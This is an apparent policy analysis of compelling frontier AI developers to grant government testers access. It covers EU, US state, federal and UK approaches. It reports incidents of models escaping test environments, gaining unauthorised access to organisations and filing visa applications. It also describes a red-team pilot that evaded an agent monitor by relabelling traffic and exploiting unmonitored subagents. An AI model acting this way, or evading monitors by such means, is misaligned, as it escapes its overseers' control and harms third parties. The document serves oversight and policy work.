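The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models, since they gained that experience by working with developers. However, the regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have had such contracts.

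Refusing access is a separate offence. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission generally must act within five years of the conduct, and a request for access restarts that period.

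Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. In urgent cases it can block a model before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence shows a breach of the Act. A developer's decision to skip a voluntary test would not by itself meet that standard.

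These powers may have influenced companies before they took effect. In the spring, OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to share Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said that once enforcement started in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic agreed to provide access in June, after months of requests. The approaching deadline probably helped, though the company might have agreed anyway.

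The AI Office has limited capacity to use its powers. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier this year, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff. Enforcement could also provoke political retaliation. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, The Next Web reported.

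### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose whether to sign, fills in the details. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk.

The evaluators do not have to work for a government. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the requirements for them as relevant academic or professional expertise and strict security and confidentiality. A developer could comply by hiring a private evaluator, even if it refused access to every government institute.

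Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's activations and gradients, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety measures. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. A developer and an evaluator could disagree in good faith about whether a week with a chat interface is enough.

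One of two exceptions lets a signatory skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, which depends partly on the two models' benchmark results, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. This makes sense for a small update but would be hard to justify for a model as capable as Mythos 5.1.

The other exception applies when a signatory can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Few such evaluators exist, so this could easily happen to an honest company. It could also happen to a company that offers terms no careful evaluator would accept, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that company's efforts were reasonable.

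A developer that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests show that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters by other means. Signing therefore mainly makes it clearer what the AI Office will check. Articles 91 to 93 apply to a company whether or not it signs.

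Much of this system still relies on what developers say about themselves. In November, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders, arguing that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They said the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

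### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. This was the Commission's first known use of its new powers. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, didn't name the recipients.

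In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the Hugging Face break-in and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

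In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the Commission has apparently not yet used Article 92 to demand access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

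It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development, and the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the Commission compares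 this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading is more natural for the unreleased research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale during the incident, is less clear.

The Commission could also focus on the companies' conduct instead of the models' status. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) partly supports this approach, since it describes evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle." But a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it, and a court may eventually have to settle the question.

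If Scannell is right, the Commission has no clear power over a model that a developer uses only in its own research. Under the official's view, the Commission can act after such a model has done harm in Europe, but it can't test the model beforehand.

### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their definitions of catastrophic risk are almost identical. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

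| Law | Can officials demand to test the model? | Required outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Evaluation by the AI Office or its appointed experts, if the Commission orders one | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
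| Illinois SB 315 | No | Annual audit by a firm the developer hires, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Large developers in California must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could truthfully report that none were involved. These reports make it easier to notice when a developer withdraws from testing, but the law does not prohibit withdrawal.

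Illinois will require an independent audit of a developer's compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 7, 2026, and the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

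The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber passed to the other, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

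The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. State officials can request access to the report, but they also get a redacted version.

An Illinois audit checks a company's procedures, and the bill doesn't require the auditor to test a model. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes 90% of a set of hacking tasks. If its new model completes 85%, an auditor can confirm that the developer followed its framework, even if an outside expert would have set the limit at 50%. But the framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, which government testers rarely get to examine.

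The Illinois bill also requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California has a similar requirement. In both states the developer writes the summary, and the Illinois bill exempts the summaries from public records requests.

Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow because most of its categories require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophe occurred, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

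The Hugging Face break-in might therefore not have counted. It could qualify only under a category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. That category excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so lawyers could argue either way.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is 0.015% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, and a 3% European fine would be 200 times as large. A company that feared a damaging audit might find it cheaper to pay the fine. But it would still have to defend a lawsuit from the state's attorney general, and the bad publicity could cost it more than the fine.

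### The White House demand for incident reports

The federal government has no comparable statute, but in October 2026 a White House task force said that AI companies must report security incidents. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, 19 of them in August. None were processed, and the model compromised no agency systems.

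The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, told Axios that companies had a national security obligation to disclose such incidents and fix the problems, and that this was not voluntary. The statement did not specify how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

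The legal basis is also unclear. Aydogan mentions no law that gives the task force this power, and a White House statement can't create a new legal duty on its own. Executive Order 14409 doesn't obviously create one either, because its testing section sets up a voluntary framework. The administration may have an existing national security law in mind, but until it names one, a company can't tell which law it would break by staying silent.

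Most companies will probably comply anyway, given how much harm the administration can do them in other ways. But the demand applies only after something has gone wrong, and it gives officials no right to examine a model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has firmer legal authority. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are formal orders it can ask a court to enforce, for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny. Like the European Commission's requests under Article 91, these demands can produce records of what happened, but the FTC would not itself test a model's hacking or biology skills.

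### One refusal in London, Washington and Brussels

Suppose an American developer launches a powerful new model worldwide on March 1, 2027, and declines to let any government test it first.

The UK's AISI can ask for access again, and ministers can complain publicly or make access a condition of government contracts, but AISI can't fine the company or delay the launch. From March 1, it can test the public product through an ordinary account. It can't count on learning what EU regulators find, because the EU regulation protects companies' business secrets and gives foreign institutes no right to the results.

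CAISI, in Washington, is in much the same position, because neither its agreements nor the executive order compels the company to take part. The administration could pressure the company through contracts, or the Commerce Department could try another export restriction like the one it imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. Such a restriction might stop foreign customers from using the model, but it would not give CAISI a copy. State officials could check whether the company had published the required documents and, in Illinois from 2028, whether it had hired an auditor.

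The AI Office in Brussels can begin a process that ends in compulsory access. The deadlines in this example are invented because the law lets the Commission set most of them.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The developer launches the model |
| March 8 | The Commission requests information under Article 91 |
| March 29 | The developer replies, and the AI Office finds the answers insufficient |
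| April 12 | After consulting the AI Board, the Commission demands access within two weeks |
| April 26 | Testing begins, or the developer refuses and risks a fine |
| May 21 | Twenty working days of testing end |

Even if the developer cooperates from April onwards, the Commission gets its results 81 days after launch. It could save time by investigating systemic risk without first requesting information. If it began on launch day and the other steps took just as long, testing would end on April 23, 53 days after launch.

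The Commission might demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU. The Next Web reports that it can, and Article 92 doesn't mention a release date. But such a demand would be hard to reconcile with the official's assurance that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, and the Commission is not publicly known to have made one.

If the developer sells the model only in the United States, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission has a much weaker claim because the model isn't on the EU market, and AISI can't buy an account. If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, CAISI can't buy one either. California and Illinois would then be the most likely to receive any routine information about the model, in quarterly summaries that the developer writes.

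## What mandatory access would change

If the law required developers to give government testers access, they could no longer opt out of testing. Whether they could still get around a test in other ways would depend on how legislators wrote the law. In the EU, the Commission can demand access to a model, but releasing a new model does not automatically lead to a test.

### The parts of an access duty

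A duty that dealt with all the weaknesses of voluntary testing would need at least seven parts.

| Part of the duty | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that includes internal use | Staff use a model for weeks before any test, or the developer never releases it | The developer is still the first to know that such a model exists |
| A fixed testing period | Late submission and tests of only a few days | Behaviour too rare for a short test to find |
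| The testers' choice of versions | A version unlike the product, or one picked for its score | A secret swap, unless testers check for one |
| Notice of changes | Updates that the developer calls minor | Arguments over which changes are important |
| Retesting after release | Weaker filters and new tools | Harm done before the retest |
| A right to publish | Hidden or softened findings | Evidence too sensitive to print |
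| A penalty | Refusal and withdrawal | Companies the government can't reach or won't punish |

The trigger for mandatory access is probably the hardest part of the law to draft. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is simple, and developers know in advance when they will cross it, but a little extra training afterwards can make a model much more dangerous. A threshold based on capability is more accurate, but someone has to test the model to find out whether it applies. A law could cover models above a computing power threshold, plus any model that does clearly better than the last one the government tested.

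Developers save many checkpoints during training, and testing all of them would waste time. It makes more sense to start testing when people outside the training team begin using the model for real work. The government would then need a way to learn when this happens. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued after this year's containment failures that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and that governments need to see more of how companies use models internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

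In the earlier hypothetical timeline, staff began using a model on January 11, 2027, and the government's findings arrived 72 days later. If the developer had to give testers access on the day staff use began, a test of 20 working days would end on February 5, after 25 days of untested use. A ban on wide internal use during the test would cut that to zero, but the developer's staff would lose nearly four weeks' work with their best model. Either way, the testers would have examined a January checkpoint, so they would still need to run a shorter test on the version released in the spring.

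A fixed testing period should bind both sides, guaranteeing testers a minimum amount of time and giving the developer a date after which it no longer has to wait.

Testers should be able to ask for a helpful-only version to measure capabilities and the finished product to measure safeguards. They also need permission to keep the tested version. They need permission to open ordinary accounts without telling the developer too, because official tests alone missed Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software.

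After release, the developer would report changes to the weights, filters, tools or reasoning budget, and the testers would decide which changes required another test. The testers would publish their conclusions and state whether the developer had removed anything important. The penalty has to be larger than what a developer expects to lose from a bad finding, so for the biggest companies it should be a share of revenue.

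Even a law with all seven parts wouldn't make the tests good. An agency that relied on outdated hacking challenges could give every model a clean result and leave the public more confident than it should be. A legislature also can't stop a model from recognising a test. Testers might learn more about a model that does this from records of its ordinary work inside the company, which is another reason to include internal use in the duty.

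A mandate still wouldn't reach some foreign developers. A country can bind any company that sells in its market, but a foreign developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to sell there. AISI and CAISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 after its release, and a British or American requirement would probably not have given them earlier access.

### Admitting testers and blocking a release

A developer could give testers the access the law required, receive a report of serious safety problems and still release the model immediately. To prevent this, a government needs a separate power to delay, restrict or forbid a release.

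OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether the government should have the power to block a model's release. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law the day after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory but would not let the centre block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let officials "block or deter" the release of any model that had a serious chance of causing a catastrophe.

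OpenAI's deadline rule would protect developers from a slow or understaffed agency. It would also let a government that disliked testing end it without repealing the law, by giving CAISI too little money to finish on time. Legislators could reduce that risk by guaranteeing CAISI's funding and pausing the deadline whenever a developer is late with something the testers need.

There is a good argument for giving testers access without a veto. In the earlier illustration, a developer loses L after a bad finding, and a veto makes L much larger because the company could lose the whole product. The larger loss would drive developers away from voluntary testing, but they can't leave compulsory testing, so it gives them a stronger reason to hide things from the testers.

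Still, it would be strange if officials learned that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and had no power to stop its release. They would probably turn to whatever other law was available, as the Commerce Department did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. Giving officials a power to block releases, with written limits, seems safer than leaving them to improvise with other laws.

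Emergency powers are narrower. A bipartisan House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials could use such an order against a model on the developer's own servers, but it would do little about one whose weights people had already downloaded.

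### Proposals in the United States

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the broadest current plan on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely, but rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable. The plan has five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems improving themselves without human involvement, and control over the pace of progress across the industry.

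The first two of the five principles reported in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, come closest to a full access duty. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would run mandatory tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Officials could block commercial releases, internal use and even training runs, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Stanton's summary does not specify how long testing would last, which versions of a model would be tested or any fine, so legislators would have to settle those details.

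Amodei's main argument for compulsion is that even if most companies behave safely, "the defection of one company" can put the public at risk. This supports a duty on all companies more strongly than it supports any particular test. Anthropic would also gain commercially if the law held its rivals to precautions it already takes.

The American AI Security Act is narrower. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on September 18, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site. The bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could check whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That list leaves out loss of control. Mills mentions no penalty, testing period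 or power to block, so the strength of the duty is unclear. The bill fits Gottheimer's earlier position. On the day Trump signed the executive order, Gottheimer said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

An older Senate bill sets a clearer penalty. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in 2025 that developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. At that minimum, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose just under 2% of its daily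 revenue for as long as it refused testing. A company in a close race might pay the fine for a month or two.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, takes the same approach as the Illinois law. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its incident rules go further than those of Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, explains that a developer would have to report loss of control of a model within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would very probably qualify. Such a report could trigger testing of a model that the developer never planned to release.

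In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Could officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Government agencies or licensed private testers | Yes, including for internal use |
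| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | No |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Unclear |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department | At least if the developer skips the test |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Not among its reported provisions |

A federal law could override state laws. OpenAI proposes copying the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then barring states from going further. In its legislative framework, Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strict as the strongest measures in that framework.

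Massachusetts could require testing of AI models before Congress does. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the state Senate passed a provision in July that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. But the provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version has no similar provision. The two chambers have been negotiating since July 30, and the bill lapses if they don't agree by January 5.

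None of the federal bills is close to passing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic." Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, so supporters would need enough Republican votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate.

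### Britain's choice

Britain has no comparable bill. A parliamentary committee called for dedicated AI legislation in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, including disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

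Burnham's order of priorities has some merit. The developers AISI most wants to test are American, and a company that disliked a British access requirement could delay its launch in Britain. The White House also showed in September that it could obstruct AISI's access. An agreement with Washington might therefore be worth more than a British statute.

A group that includes the United States and China is unlikely to agree soon on a testing period or a fine. Parliament could meanwhile give AISI a right of access to models on sale in Britain, similar to the Commission's right under EU law. A developer selling a model to the British public could then not refuse to supply the version that testers need, though the right would not cover unreleased American models.

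### Evaluators inside the company

The best voluntary alternative to a legal duty is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work within a company. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, these independent evaluators have access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments. They can try to get past the company's monitoring, read its incident logs and ask engineers how things work in practice.

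METR ran the first pilot in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitors checked only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The staff member could change a single setting to relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. The system also failed to monitor "subagents," the helpers that an agent starts for itself, because of a separate bug. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an outside tester would probably have missed it.

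The pilot covered only some of the monitoring. METR's account of it does not mention what Anthropic does after a monitor raises an alarm, and even a good alarm is of little use if nobody reads it promptly.

METR and Redwood Research carried out the second assessment at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They planned two days on site and needed six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits. They were investigating one incident after the harm had occurred, so their work provides little evidence of how well such a team would prevent the next one. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, no outside team has yet tested the controls that are supposed to contain a developer's agents when monitoring fails.

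Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, because companies change their internal systems too often for an occasional visit to give lasting assurance. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, if that failed, eventually to a government body. The proposal would cover internal use better than most of the bills before Congress.

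The weakness is that the company still decides whether to begin or continue testing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may invite evaluators when it expects good results, and they suggest that contracts could let it withdraw before publication. Companies could then withhold results, as the health plans did when they stopped publishing their scores. Surprise visits would give a truer picture of normal conditions, but developers are less likely to agree to them.

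SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have made a weaker promise. In September they signed a White House accord with four commitments and no deadlines. They agreed on deadlines on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
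| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" but said the meeting added weight to it, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. But the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31, as promised, and still have no completed audit a year later.

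Voluntary embedded assessments are fragile because developers can refuse them. Amodei's plan would remove that choice by legally requiring every frontier developer to host evaluators. The pilots are useful preparation for such a law, since they show what evaluators need and how long the work takes.

### Evidence from nuclear inspection

Permanent outside inspection is normal in some industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and federal bank examiners are continuously present at the largest American banks, as Charnock and colleagues note. Nuclear plants must protect their security arrangements and banks their customers' information, so the need for confidentiality does not rule out letting inspectors in.

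Inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors based at the plant and the legal power to shut it down. Months earlier, it had given the company about six more weeks before the plant had to shut down for inspection. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to limit the cost to the company, though the commission's chairman disputed this.

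The Davis-Besse case suggests that a regulator with all the powers it needs can still hesitate to use them when a delay is expensive. An AI agency would face the same pressure without a record comparable to the decades of experience nuclear engineers had with corrosion.

### Objections to compulsion

Developers worry first about leaks, because evaluators with deep access could expose training methods or even help someone steal a model's weights. Other industries have practical ways to reduce this risk. In American patent cases, for example, experts read a company's source code on secured computers without taking copies, and every inspection is logged. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators under a strict ban on joining competitors could pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

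These precautions offer less protection against a government that wants to use what it learns. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it might be tempted to keep quiet about software flaws that a model finds during a test. If the NSA is made the tester by law, the law should also require it to report such flaws to the companies that can fix them.

Delay is easier to limit. If testing begins when staff start using a model, most of it can take place while the developer prepares the launch. Only the check of the finished version has to come at the end. Urgent security fixes should be exempt from any waiting period, because a flaw left open for a week could do more harm than an untested repair.

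It is less clear that enough qualified testers exist. Suppose six developers each start using six new models internally every year, and each test needs five people for 20 working days. That comes to 3,600 working days a year, or about 16 full-time testers working 220 days each. AISI alone has about six times as many technical staff, so running the tests looks manageable, but someone also has to write new tests, attack safeguards and investigate odd results. These jobs need the people who are hardest to hire. A law that required testing without paying for testers would produce the poor tests its critics expect. The government could charge developers a fee for each test, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

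Political misuse is a more serious danger. An administration with the power to block models could use it against a company it disliked, and the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June shows how quickly a government can take a product off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recommends that any attempt to restrict a model come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule it. Anthropic also asks for procedural, judicial and structural limits on the agency's discretion.

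Courts are slow, though, and a developer that won its case after four months might find that competitors had already overtaken its model. Congress could make a blocking order expire after 30 days unless a judge extended it, which would force officials to produce evidence quickly. Access without a power to block carries much less of this risk, although officials could still test one company harder than another or leak an embarrassing result.

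Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the body that regulates it. Large developers might shape the rules so that only they can afford to comply, and critics have fair reason to be suspicious because OpenAI and Anthropic have helped draft proposals. A regulator may also grow too friendly with the companies it sees every day. Nuclear, banking and audit rules are meant to prevent this by rotating inspectors or restricting the jobs they can take afterwards. Rotation means that each new inspector has to learn the company's systems from scratch. The FRONTIER Act would add an outside check by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent.

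Voluntary arrangements are also open to capture, perhaps more so than mandatory ones, because their terms can be kept private, while a statute would be public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House's unpublished August framework annoyed smaller developers, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it.

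Compliance would burden smaller companies most, because a legal and security team that is a minor expense for OpenAI could take up a large part of a start-up's budget. Thresholds based on computing power already exempt most of them. A small company that does train a model above the threshold should still have it tested, because instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous when they come from a start-up's model. The government could lend the company security staff or waive its fee.

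The loss of candour is the problem that good drafting can do least to prevent. Developers now give testers prototypes and talk to them daily, partly because the relationship is voluntary. If the law required access, lawyers may answer testers' questions instead, and engineers may stop writing down their doubts. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators can't see. They also describe how a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, which might discourage other companies from commissioning such reports.

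But voluntary assessment has a chilling effect too. According to the same paper, a company that invites evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid. Requiring every company to admit evaluators would remove that disadvantage. To keep engineers talking, legislators could bar prosecutors from using what staff tell testers in good faith, while punishing anyone who lies to testers or destroys records. They could also leave room for voluntary work beyond the legal minimum, such as AISI's months of attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which a statute is unlikely to specify in advance.
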